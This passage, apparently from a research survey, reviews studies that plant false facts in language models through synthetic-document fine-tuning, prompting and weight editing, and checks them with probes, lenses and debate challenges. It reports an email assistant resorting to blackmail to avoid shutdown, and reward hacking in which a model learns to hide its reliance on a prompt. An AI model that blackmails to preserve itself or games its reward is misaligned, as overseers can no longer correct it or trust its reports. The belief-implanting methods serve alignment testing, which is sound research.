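The model seems to learn the general rule from the variety of facts in training. The larger training sets also contained more documents, since each fact came with 100, but adding documents about the same facts helped much less. With 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

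The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, belief started lower, at about 0.16 after 100 training facts, and rose to about 0.6 after 4,000.

In a scenario test, this method automatically holds out every consequence of the false fact. The model was never trained on a document about the tower's demolition, so it can't have memorized a guidebook that leaves the tower out. One model could also be tested on hundreds of false facts, whereas Slocum and colleagues had only five in most of their classes. But the fact is still in the prompt while the model writes, so the test can't show whether the model would have recalled it unprompted.

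On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model did nearly as well as ordinary SDF for most kinds of fact, but on downstream tasks it cited the prompt much more often. The model did worst on events after its knowledge cutoff, which are usually the easiest to inject by ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model having no memories of such events, so that it traces the fact to the prompt, its only possible source.

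The result was less encouraging for Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model they tried. With 1,000 or more training facts, it acted on about 90% of new facts, but at most 20% of the time it did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the tag openly. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they are better at detecting conflicts between a tagged fact and their other knowledge.

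### Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag

To make the model cite the tag or the prompt less often, they added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question about a tagged fact, and a judge read each answer along with its reasoning. An answer scored 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the tag or the prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. Training then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

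The model cited the tag less often, and its belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF on some of the tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of success. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model might simply have learned to stop mentioning the tag, without believing the fact any more than before.

This can easily happen, as it did in some of their failed runs. At a higher learning rate, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 1.0. In an earlier version, the reward also gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. Belief rose to 0.95, but between 78% and 93% of the answers that followed the fact cited the prompt.

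The judge could also be lenient. In one sample that it passed, the tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the model's reasoning gave that date "as per the given account". The judge may have allowed this because the user's question used similar wording, but it is an odd way to describe something one believes.

Because the answers were now harder to trust, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how activations at a middle layer would affect the final layer and lists the words they make most likely. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts just after the model had read the tag.

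| Model | Statement in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact it didn't train on | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The original model registers a false statement as false, but the prompt-conditioned model barely distinguishes it from a true one. Repeating the reading with a lens fitted to each trained model gave the same result, so a mismatch between lens and model probably didn't cause the low count.

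This is better evidence than the answers alone, since the reward never depended on the activations. But it has at least two explanations. The model may represent the tagged statement as true, or it may have learned not to question anything in the tag. The count would be close to zero either way. When the experimenters gave the trained models false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count was between 0.31 and 0.34, so at least some of the doubt returned.

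The push-back test checks whether the model keeps to the false fact when a user argues with it. The user asks about the tagged fact, then asks whether the model is sure, and finally says that authoritative sources state the opposite. On 80 facts, the original model kept to the false fact through both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model and 55% after reinforcement learning. That is a large improvement on plain prompting, but ordinary SDF held up better, especially on egregious facts and events after the cutoff.

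Ideally, the lens would predict which facts the model will keep to. Before reinforcement learning it didn't, since the correlation between a fact's falsity count and how often the model kept to it was only 0.03. Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to keep to a fact less often when its falsity count was higher.

Sutradhar and Roger had hoped to use the method in alignment tests, where a model might behave differently if it believed the situation was real. They tried a scenario that tests whether an email assistant resorts to blackmail when it learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The trained version of Qwen3.6-27B resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, in 8 with a statement in the tag that the deployment was real, and in 13 with the same statement in the ordinary system prompt. These differences are too small to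 show an effect. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so the tag had little suspicion to remove.

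## What generated text shows after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning puts the false fact in the model's weights, so the experimenter can leave it out of the prompt and see whether it turns up in the scenarios. Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Tell, don't show*. Their opening example is a weather report for London in 2050. A model could copy the temperatures in the weather reports it was trained on, or it could raise them because its training data also included scientific papers about climate change.

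The models were trained on three smaller tasks rather than on climate change. The tasks were built to have the same conflict, in which the examples in the training data suggest one thing and plain statements suggest another.

### Teachers from Italy

In one task, the model completes prompts such as "Teacher from Spain:" with a short profile that begins with the teacher's gender. In the training examples, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, or the reverse. Some countries had no example profiles. If Italy was one of them, the training data might instead contain 200 differently worded statements that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. When the European examples were mostly men, a model that followed the examples would make an Italian teacher female about 20% of the time, while one that followed the statements would do so about 90% of the time.

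Meinke and Evans compared a model trained on both kinds of text with one trained only on the examples. When the statements favour women, the effect is

log [*p*_both(female) / *p*_both(male)] − log [*p*_examples(female) / *p*_examples(male)],

and the sign flips when they favour men. An effect of *e* multiplies the odds by exp(*e*). The last column of this table uses that rule to show what each average effect would do to a country that starts at 20%.

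| Model | Average effect | 20% would become |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

The statements moved every model in the right direction, but no model came close to 90%. Size made little difference, which is surprising because the largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

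A model could produce this shift without understanding the statements, just by associating "Italy" with "female". The experimenters tested this with three variations. In the largest GPT-3 model, the effect fell from 0.52 to 0.35 when the statements mentioned "women" but never "female", to 0.31 when the prompts named a capital city instead of the country, and to 0.22 when the statements named only a country's largest cities. Most of the reduced effects were still statistically significant, so simple word association can't explain all of the shift.

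In a test closer to scenario generation, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) wrote profiles that began with the teacher's name, so it usually generated a man's or a woman's name before it stated the gender. The effect was still 0.87. The fine-tuning statements had changed a detail they never mentioned, and experimenters hope to see the same kind of change in a counterfactual scenario, such as a diary that leaves out the Eiffel Tower.

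The other two tasks gave smaller effects. In one, the examples showed an assistant refusing to give medical advice, while statements said that it should give advice about particular body parts. The average effect was 0.58, which the paper equates with a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance of giving advice, but its own formula gives about 1.8%. In the weather task, which used months instead of future decades, an effect of 0.34 was enough to raise a 20% chance of rain to 26%. When the experimenters used years instead, the statements had no measurable effect.

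Meinke and Evans concluded that statements influence what a model generates weakly but systematically, and that examples influence it more strongly. They left open whether the model retrieves a statement while generating text or had already inferred its consequences during training.

When an injected fact contradicts real history, the pretraining data supplies the opposing examples. That data includes a great many Paris guidebooks that mention the Eiffel Tower, and fine-tuning documents about the tower's demolition have to outweigh them all. Two hundred paraphrases would probably not be enough. Slocum and colleagues' diversity experiment is consistent with this, since paraphrases generalized worse than the other training texts they tested.

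### Four versions of one model

Slocum and colleagues used far more text per fact, and their evaluation was much closer to a scenario test. They gave downstream tasks, causal questions, and Fermi estimates to four versions of Llama 3.3 70B: the unmodified model, one with the false fact in its prompt, one with directly edited weights, and one trained with SDF. They scored each version by the share of its clear answers that fit the injected fact better than the actual one.

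The prompted and SDF models used the false facts widely in all three kinds of task, while the edited model mostly failed to. The result is more impressive for the SDF model because its training documents looked nothing like a request to write software with a set of tools.

The results depended heavily on the class of fact. High scores on events after the knowledge cutoff are weak evidence that SDF worked, since the unmodified model also scored high on them. For false events before the cutoff and subtle technical claims, SDF usually overwrote what the model knew. Both the SDF model and the prompted model scored high on downstream tasks, except on egregious facts.

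Yet some of the most striking individual successes involve egregious facts, such as the 450°F cake and the inverse cube law of gravity. The false gravity law affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, even though discussions of planet searches don't normally mention the exponent in Newton's law.

It is harder to say whether the model drew the right conclusion. With an attractive force of *K*/*r*³, a planet of mass *m* and angular momentum *L* has the effective potential

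*U*(*r*) = (*L*²/*m* − *K*) / (2*r*²).

Except when *L*²/*m* exactly equals *K*, this effective potential either only rises or only falls with distance, so it has no minimum where a planet could settle into a stable orbit. Newton's real law does produce one. A model that followed the false law strictly should therefore predict almost no planets, and that would rule out Earth too. Slocum and colleagues mention the case in a single sentence and don't give the estimates. It shows that the model used the false law in its calculation, but not that it had revised the rest of its astronomy to fit.

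The class averages for egregious facts therefore probably combine facts that spread well with facts that hardly spread. The missing Eiffel Tower is easier to reason about than most, so it might spread better than average, though nobody has tested this.

### Three estimates of the same quantity

Slocum and colleagues published answers from three versions of the model, so the tuition estimate in the Fibonacci example shows how much a Fermi estimate can reveal.

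| Version | Programmes | Students in each | Yearly tuition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | About $61 million |
| Prompted | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23 million |
| Directly edited | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The SDF and prompted models both cited the false claim as a reason for demand, while the edited model never mentioned it. However, the prompted model's total was similar to the edited model's. The SDF model's higher total might reflect a belief that such courses are popular or just different guesses, and one answer from each model isn't enough to tell which.

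The judge for Fermi estimates requires specific false details, so the scores mostly measure how often a model brings the injected fact into its reasoning, not how often the fact changes the answer.

Readers also can't tell from the text whether a model was prompted or fine-tuned. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology and neuroscience, a prompted model and a fine-tuned one gave almost the same answer, with the same five headings and the same invented researchers. Sutradhar and Roger's rule, which fails any answer that cites the prompt, can distinguish such models on these tasks. It would help less with scenarios, since a model writing a soldier's letter home has no reason to cite its prompt.

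Slocum and colleagues also combined the two methods by stating the false fact in the SDF model's prompt. This raised scores slightly for subtle claims and events before the cutoff, but significantly lowered them for egregious claims, perhaps because an explicit statement makes the absurdity easier for the model to detect. A reminder in the prompt may not always raise the follow rate.

The injected facts carried over into other languages. Although the models were trained only on English documents, their answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean agreed with the false facts as often as their English answers did. It would therefore be reasonable to add a diary in French to the tower scenarios, though writing one would be harder for the model than answering a translated question.

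### Why editing one statement left the rest alone

Direct editing changes a few weights by calculation, with no training on documents. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced an influential version called ROME in 2022. It treats a weight matrix *W* inside the network as a lookup table. A vector *k* that represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, goes in, and a vector *v* = *Wk* with information about the subject comes out. To move the tower to Rome, the method finds a vector *v** that makes the model answer "Rome", then calculates the new matrix

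*W*′ = *W* + (*v** − *Wk**)(*C*⁻¹*k**)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k**)ᵀ*k**),

where *k** is the vector for the tower and *C* summarizes the vectors that usually enter the matrix. Multiplying *W*′ by *k** gives exactly *v**, and the *C* term keeps the change to other subjects small.

Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a later method from the same family. It restricts the update further, to directions that a large set of reference facts doesn't use. If *k* represents one of those facts and Δ is the update, then Δ*k* = 0, so the model's output for that fact stays the same. They calculated the restriction from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

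This design suits someone who wants to correct one fact without damaging the rest. It may be a handicap for counterfactual history, because it protects many facts that ought to change. If the Eiffel Tower came down in 1909, facts about Paris restaurants, postcards and skylines should change as well.

Slocum and colleagues emphasize that AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short object, while their false facts are stories several paragraphs long. They broke each story, or "universe context", into single-sentence claims and edited them in together. A claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" was too vague for the model to connect with the other claims about Kansas. Adding the state, the year and the subject made the claim clear, but AlphaEdit reads the subject's vector at the subject's last token, and that vector also contains information about all the words before it. The edit can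 therefore attach to that particular sentence instead of to the amendment.

Using more compute to generate many rewordings of each claim and edit them all into the model brought no consistent improvement. The comparison is a little unfair to direct editing, which its inventors built for single associations, but it does show that editing a set of sentences separately doesn't produce a changed history.

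### When documents changed opinions but not behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a less encouraging result for SDF. Besides the political conversations described earlier, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but didn't change the models' answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks. The conversations did affect behaviour on a downstream task, so the researchers concluded that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on facts in documents.

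Part of the disagreement with Slocum and colleagues may come from what the tasks require. Oven code needs a temperature, and a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F can use that number. But a model that believes new facts about factory farming can still write the beef recipe a user asked for. To refuse or suggest lentils, it would also have to care about those facts and think the user wanted to hear them. Such a task tests a belief and a preference together, so a failure doesn't show which was missing.

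Results also depend on how close the tasks are to the training documents. The trading task, for instance, stayed close to the universe context, so a model could pass it more easily. The training recipe could also explain why direct answers were good and downstream ones poor, because training on too few kinds of document would produce the same pattern.

Another team found this pattern in the early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using a recipe based on Slocum and colleagues' own. SDF reliably produced the intended belief when models were asked about it directly, but the belief often didn't show up in downstream tasks. The team used about 4,600 documents per universe context, or some 10 million tokens, which is half as much text as Slocum and colleagues used, in roughly a ninth as many documents. The team left out the marker and the web pages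 that make a model less likely to mention the injected fact, and found no clear signs in its transcripts that the models doubted what they had learned.

This team also left the consequences it was testing for out of its documents. It wanted to know whether a model would change its behaviour after learning that certain behaviour earns rewards, so none of the documents showed an AI behaving that way. Otherwise the model could simply have imitated the examples.

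These results show that success on direct questions is a poor guide to what the scenarios will contain. The tower itinerary is closer to the oven code than to the beef recipe because the model has to choose which sights to include, and the injected fact rules one out.

### Old bird names and a new century

An injected fact can also spread much further than intended. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then responded as if it were the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

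Nobody had told the model what year it was. A comparison of two explanations for the training data suggests why it might have drifted so far. One is that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, and the other is that the speaker is modern but uses old names for birds alone. Both predict the old names equally well, so

P(old century | names) / P(modern with old bird names | names) = P(old century) / P(modern with old bird names).

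Both explanations fit the names equally well, so the result depends on the model's prior expectations. Pretraining data contains plenty of text by people from the nineteenth century and very little by modern people with this one peculiar habit, so the model favors the broader explanation. This account is idealized, but it fits the earlier description of a prompt as evidence about its source.

It also helps to explain why the effects of training on bird names spread when those of training on documents about factory farming did not. The bird data, like the political conversations, trained the model to answer in a certain way, while the farming documents only contained statements. Meinke and Evans found that examples outweigh statements when the two conflict. Training the model's answers directly may therefore change far more of its writing than training on documents does, and give less control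 over what changes.

A model could pass the Eiffel Tower test for the wrong reason. If most of the synthetic documents imitate newspapers and letters from around 1910, the model might learn the old-fashioned voice along with the false fact and start writing as if it lived in the past. If it wrote as if the year were before 1889, it would leave the tower out of Paris because nobody had built it yet. Spreading the documents' dates over the whole century should reduce this risk, and a few questions about recent inventions would show whether it had worked.

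Sutradhar and Roger found a different kind of unwanted spread. They asked models to complete the sentence "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with *e* replaced by the name of a person, place or thing. Their measure is

separation = average P(real) for 24 real entities − average P(real) for 24 fictional ones,

which is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly and 0 for one that can't tell them apart at all. The fictional entities included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the Ondari River. Ordinary SDF on a single false fact weakened the separation. The prompt-conditioned model kept most of it, perhaps because its training also included ordinary requests that it had to answer as the original model would. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no such difference between the models.

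An invented museum in a tourist's itinerary might therefore have nothing to do with the demolition. One could check by training a second model with SDF on a true fact, using the same number of documents, and seeing whether its itineraries also include invented places.

### Period prose and models that never saw the future

Counterfactual scenarios often have to sound as if they were written in another period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared three ways to do this, using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They prompted GPT-4o with the date and examples of period prose, fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and built GPT-1914, a model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

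An automated judge estimated the publication date of each continuation from its text. Underwood and colleagues then compared the distribution of these estimates with the distribution for real passages, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Method | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o with 20 examples | 0.350 |
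| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |

Prompting failed badly, and adding more examples didn't help. Fine-tuning appeared to work even better than training only on old books. But the judge had only learned to predict dates, probably from broad features of style, so a passage could pass even if it contained something nobody knew in 1914.

To test for that, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another described beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that many people then blamed on a fungus. In a third, the writer imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers based on these passages and tested it on questions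 it hadn't trained on.

Experts rated 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for the original GPT-4o-mini. Plausibility was difficult to judge, and the experts often had to look things up. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.554, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). There was also no score for real passages to compare these figures with.

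A second test solved that problem. New experts saw four answers to the same question, one from a real book, and tried to pick out the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned answers had been as convincing as the real ones, the experts would have chosen the two about equally often.

Fine-tuning gave the model a convincing period voice without fully removing its information about later years. In the tower scenarios, a letter from occupied Paris in flawless 1940s style can still put the tower on the skyline, and a judge model that relies on style might miss the error. Evaluators should instruct the judge to check specific facts and ignore how authentic the writing sounds.

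Only training from scratch on old text keeps later knowledge out by design. GPT-1914 has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens for about $1,440 in computing. The continuations from this small model sound right for the period but often make less sense than GPT-4o's. The much larger pre-1931 model that Wilkens describes shows that larger models can be trained this way, but also that later knowledge can get in when the collection of old text contains later material.

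A model of this kind, trained only on text from before 1909, could provide a baseline for the tower. Its training text would cover the twenty-year permit and the radio experiments but not the outcome. If it generated many guidebooks for 1925, the share without a tower would show how likely demolition looked beforehand. It couldn't replace the main test, because it would never have learned that the tower survived and so would have no actual fact to overwrite.

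## Challenging the model and reading its internal activations

As the comparison with prompting showed, leaving the Eiffel Tower out of guidebooks, captions and itineraries doesn't prove that a fine-tuned model treats the demolition as true. In a summary of their work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Slocum and colleagues note that a model with only a superficial grasp of a fact might abandon it when someone argues or when the model has time to think. The experimenter can therefore challenge the model after it has written its scenarios, and also look for signs of belief in its activations.

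### A warning, a critique and a debate

Slocum and colleagues first asked the model ordinary open questions about the injected fact, then challenged the model in three ways. A judge model scored all the answers the same way.

- *Warning*: the system prompt tells the model that its latest fine-tuning contained something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught".
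- *Critique*: the model sees an answer that agrees with the injected fact. The prompt attributes the answer to another model with some false beliefs, asks what is false in it, and then repeats the original question.
- *Debate*: over four turns, Claude 4 Sonnet points out contradictions that the injected fact creates and tries to persuade the model that the fact is false.

| Challenge | False fact in the prompt | False fact trained in with SDF |
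|---|---|---|
| Warning | Belief falls substantially | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique | Belief falls substantially | Belief mostly holds, except on the least plausible facts |
| Debate | The model often gives up the fact | The model keeps most facts and often argues back |

Directly edited models also failed under pressure, though they had less to lose.

When challenged, SDF models kept affirming most classes of false facts but stopped affirming some of the egregious ones. Neither SDF nor prompting did well on egregious facts in Context Comparison, the side-by-side test, so a model could write convincing scenarios about the missing Eiffel Tower and still fail that test.

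The versions differed, for example, on the false claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022. After the warning, the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly said that voters had rejected it. In the critique, the SDF model questioned a minor detail, whether a court was still blocking the resulting abortion ban, and then repeated the false result. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% had voted against the amendment.

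In the debate, the opponent argued that such a narrow majority couldn't have changed the law so quickly. The SDF model praised the opponent's analysis but continued to defend its account, citing high rural turnout and other details from the universe context. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic" but never said that the amendment had failed.

This debate was not very demanding. A narrow majority can change a state constitution, and the opponent never mentioned the real vote count, so someone who sincerely believed the false result would have had little reason to give it up. The debate would have been a better test if the opponent had cited the real result.

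Slocum and colleagues also presented the SDF models with facts about the outside world that contradicted the injected one. The models usually kept the false belief and explained the conflict away, often with vague remarks about the need for a "nuanced understanding". Surrounding a question with up to ten provocative but irrelevant clauses made no difference, so the false answer wasn't just a reflex triggered by direct questions.

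### Using a law and then calling it false

One SDF model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly marked the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A scenario test would have shown the model using the law, but not rejecting it. Wang and colleagues saw a similar inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The training may have changed which formula the model uses in a calculation but left intact much of what it learned about gravity in pretraining. A request to find an error prompts the model to check the text against that older knowledge, a step it doesn't need to solve a physics problem.

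However, the critique prompt implies that there is an error to find. A model that accepts this has to object to something, and an egregious claim is the obvious choice. A useful control would be to give the unmodified model an accurate history of the Eiffel Tower with the same instructions. If it often "corrected" the true date of the tower's opening, a similar correction from the fine-tuned model would be weak evidence of disbelief.

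Slocum and colleagues found that models sometimes detected the falsehood better when the prompt attributed the text to another model rather than to the model being tested. An experimenter who asks a model to check its own Paris guidebook should therefore try both attributions.

### What evidence in the prompt does to true beliefs

Detailed evidence against the injected fact reduced SDF models' belief in it substantially, and by more than warnings or arguments did. Slocum and colleagues showed this by placing the models in an invented scenario where a web search returned the whole true account.

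In the reverse experiment, the search returned the *false* account to the unmodified model, which abandoned the truth about as readily for most classes of fact. Models seem to defer to authoritative documents in their prompt whether those documents are true or false, so abandoning an injected belief in response to them doesn't show that it was shallower than a belief learned in pretraining.

The evidence also had the least effect in a system prompt and the most in search results. Evidence from a user fell in between, and had more effect when the user sounded more authoritative. A model that can search while writing its Paris itinerary may therefore put the tower back in because of what it has just read. The experimenter should turn search off or record what the model found.

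A question can also challenge the injected fact without arguing against it. Sutradhar and Roger gave models the false claim that New York is a Himalayan city, then asked which ferry routes offer the best view of its skyline. A model that keeps to the false claim has to reject the premise of this ordinary question. For every class of fact, their prompt-conditioned model rejected the premise less often than models trained with ordinary SDF. Asking for the tower's opening hours would be a similar challenge.

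### When a wrong answer could hurt someone

A model that only pretends to believe the false fact can pass some of these challenges, so Slocum and colleagues also gave models a reason to stop pretending by writing scenarios in which an answer based on the false fact would cause real harm. In these scenarios, an unmodified model told to pretend agreed with the false fact much less often than the SDF model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff.

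This is better evidence than the bleach experiment that SDF does more than teach a model to play along. But a model's training against causing harm doesn't always override a role it is playing, so the test can't completely rule out pretence.

### More time to reason

A model might give up a false belief if it thought for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They injected six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and pre-cutoff classes, and lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

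- asking for up to 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day
- forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting long reasoning short and stopping the model from ending short reasoning early

Every version of the prompt told the model to look for contradictions and question the reliability of its own knowledge. None consistently reduced its belief in the false fact, and the result was similar for each class of fact. In one example, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for baking a cake but still chose 450°F.

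The model switched between the truth and the injected falsehood partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. It usually switched to the truth when the falsehood was egregious but to the falsehood when it was more plausible, so extra reasoning didn't always help.

The longest reasoning in the study was 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because the model began to repeat itself beyond that. Models now often reason for far longer, so the result doesn't show what a current model would do with an hour to check its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning hasn't rewarded models for questioning firmly held facts, and note that future training might.

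Reasoning also exposes a falsehood only if it conflicts with something else the model has learned. Nobody can work out the result of the Kansas vote by reasoning, so a model that keeps the false result after long thought hasn't passed a very hard test. The tower's demolition would be a harder test, since the model has learned about wartime photographs, radio broadcasts and millions of visitors, all of which contradict it.

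### How a truth probe works

Challenging a model tests only its answers. To get evidence from the activations, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, and Slocum and colleagues used truth probes.

To train a truth probe, researchers run many true and false statements through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. For each statement, the activations form a list of numbers, *a*. The probe calculates

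*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*), with *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *a*, *b* is an adjustable constant and *p* is the probe's estimate that the statement is true. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The language model itself stays the same.

Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on layer 35 of each altered Llama 3.3 70B model, using 200 statements that put a real entity in the right or wrong category. One entity was a Colombian airline, for which "company" would be right and "plant" wrong. They checked that the probe also worked on other simple true and false statements, then applied it to the injected facts.

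For gravity, they appended each possible answer to the same multiple-choice question, producing one statement of the inverse square law and one of the inverse cube law. In an *inverted reading*, the probe labels the false statement true *and* the true statement false, so labelling both true doesn't count. A probe that labelled each statement by a separate coin toss would give inverted readings 25% of the time.

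Both SDF and prompting produced high rates of inverted readings, except on the most egregious facts. By this measure, the model represented the injected fact as true and the actual fact as false. The standard probe gives similar results for prompted and fine-tuned models, so, like the scenarios, it can't distinguish between them.

One possible reason is that a probe trained on multiple-choice answers detects whether an answer is the one the model would predict in that context. A convincing prompt could change the predicted answer without changing what the model learned in pretraining. The probe gave more moderate results for the injected facts when Slocum and colleagues applied it to statements in ordinary conversations instead of multiple-choice answers, but it was also often wrong on the unmodified model, so those results are less reliable.

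Slocum and colleagues learned more by combining the two checks. When they added the warning about false fine-tuning and applied the probe again, inverted readings fell more for the prompted model than for the SDF model. The warning therefore affected the activations as well as the answers. A tower experiment could include the same comparison.

### A probe trained to find injected facts

The standard probe learns from ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues also trained an *adversarial* probe, whose training data includes examples of injected facts, to find any single direction in the activations that identifies the false ones.

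They injected 20 false and 20 true facts into the same model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact. That made 1.6 million documents, and they left out the ordinary web pages to save computing. They added 20 subjects that they hadn't injected, for a total of 60. They trained the probe on 59 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

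Testing on a new subject matters because each set of activations in this model contains 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to easily separate a small set of statements by chance. A direction that also works on a new subject is more likely to reflect something the false facts have in common.

The probe identified most of the injected falsehoods, but it detected none of the facts about events after the cutoff and only two of the five false events from before it. The post-cutoff misses are not very surprising, since the model had no earlier knowledge of those events for the injected facts to contradict. The three pre-cutoff facts the probe missed are better evidence of overwriting, because the pretraining data could have included the real events.

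Even when this probe can't distinguish an injected false fact from a true one, the model may still represent them differently. The probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, so a more complicated classifier might find a difference that it misses.

### Why a detectable fact may still be a believed one

An accurate probe does not prove that the model knew the detected facts were false. Training on synthetic documents can leave traces unrelated to truth, such as unusual patterns of words, and a probe could use them to pick out a fact that the model fully believes. The paper is more cautious on this point than the blog summary, which suggests that an accurate probe means the model's representations "know" which injected facts are really false.

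The 20 injected true facts were meant to reduce this problem, because a probe that labelled everything from synthetic documents as false would get them wrong. When Slocum and colleagues removed these facts from the probe's training data, the probe became better at detecting false events from before the cutoff, although it still mostly missed two. Training on synthetic documents therefore leaves a trace that a probe can use, and including true facts removes some of that advantage but perhaps not all of it.

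Slocum and colleagues investigated what the adversarial probe was detecting by comparing a similar probe with the features found by a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool breaks activations into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They examined the 20 features that best matched the probe's direction.

Unsurprisingly, features for conspiracy theories and false claims about geography or history pointed towards "false". A feature for hypothetical scenarios did too. It responded to questions about a baseball travelling at 90% of the speed of light and a snail crawling around the moon. Injected facts may therefore partly resemble what-if scenarios inside the model.

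That would matter for counterfactual history because a model that represented the tower's demolition as a supposition could still write an excellent guidebook to the altered Paris, much as the pretrained models in the seven-dimensional textbook example might write consistent science fiction. But the evidence is thin. The feature ranked only 14th by strength, and its examples mostly concern impossible physics. Several of the study's egregious facts do too, including one about bees that break the sound barrier, so the feature may respond to their subject more than to their status as suppositions.

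Other features pointed towards "true" when a text described something normal, cautious or conventional. Slocum and colleagues link these features to the many expressions of surprise in their synthetic documents. A probe that responded to surprise could detect an injected fact whether or not the model believed it. A sufficiently capable model might also notice such traces and infer that the fact was false, which is another reason to avoid expressing surprise in the documents.

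A probe also can't show whether the model *uses* the information it detects. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tested truth probes against four criteria from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity across subjects. In large models, the probes were accurate, and *steering* the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behaviour. The probes were only moderately coherent, but they worked consistently across subjects when trained on diverse data.

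An experimenter could apply the same method to the tower by steering the activations towards "false" while the model processes the claim that it was demolished, then asking for an itinerary. If the itinerary included the tower again, that would connect the probe's reading to the generated scenario much more directly than a high probe score would.

### Did neighbouring claims move too?

Slocum and colleagues' probes tested the injected facts themselves. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also probed the consequences of each fact, which is closer to the purpose of a scenario test.

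Its author used a *mass-mean* probe, which sets *w* to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. The training statements were translations between Spanish and English. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on other subjects, such as which country a city is in.

The author injected three egregiously false facts and probed 20 consequences of each, along with their negations. The table gives the average probability before and after training.

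| Injected claim and model size | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| False baking advice, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| New dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| New dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
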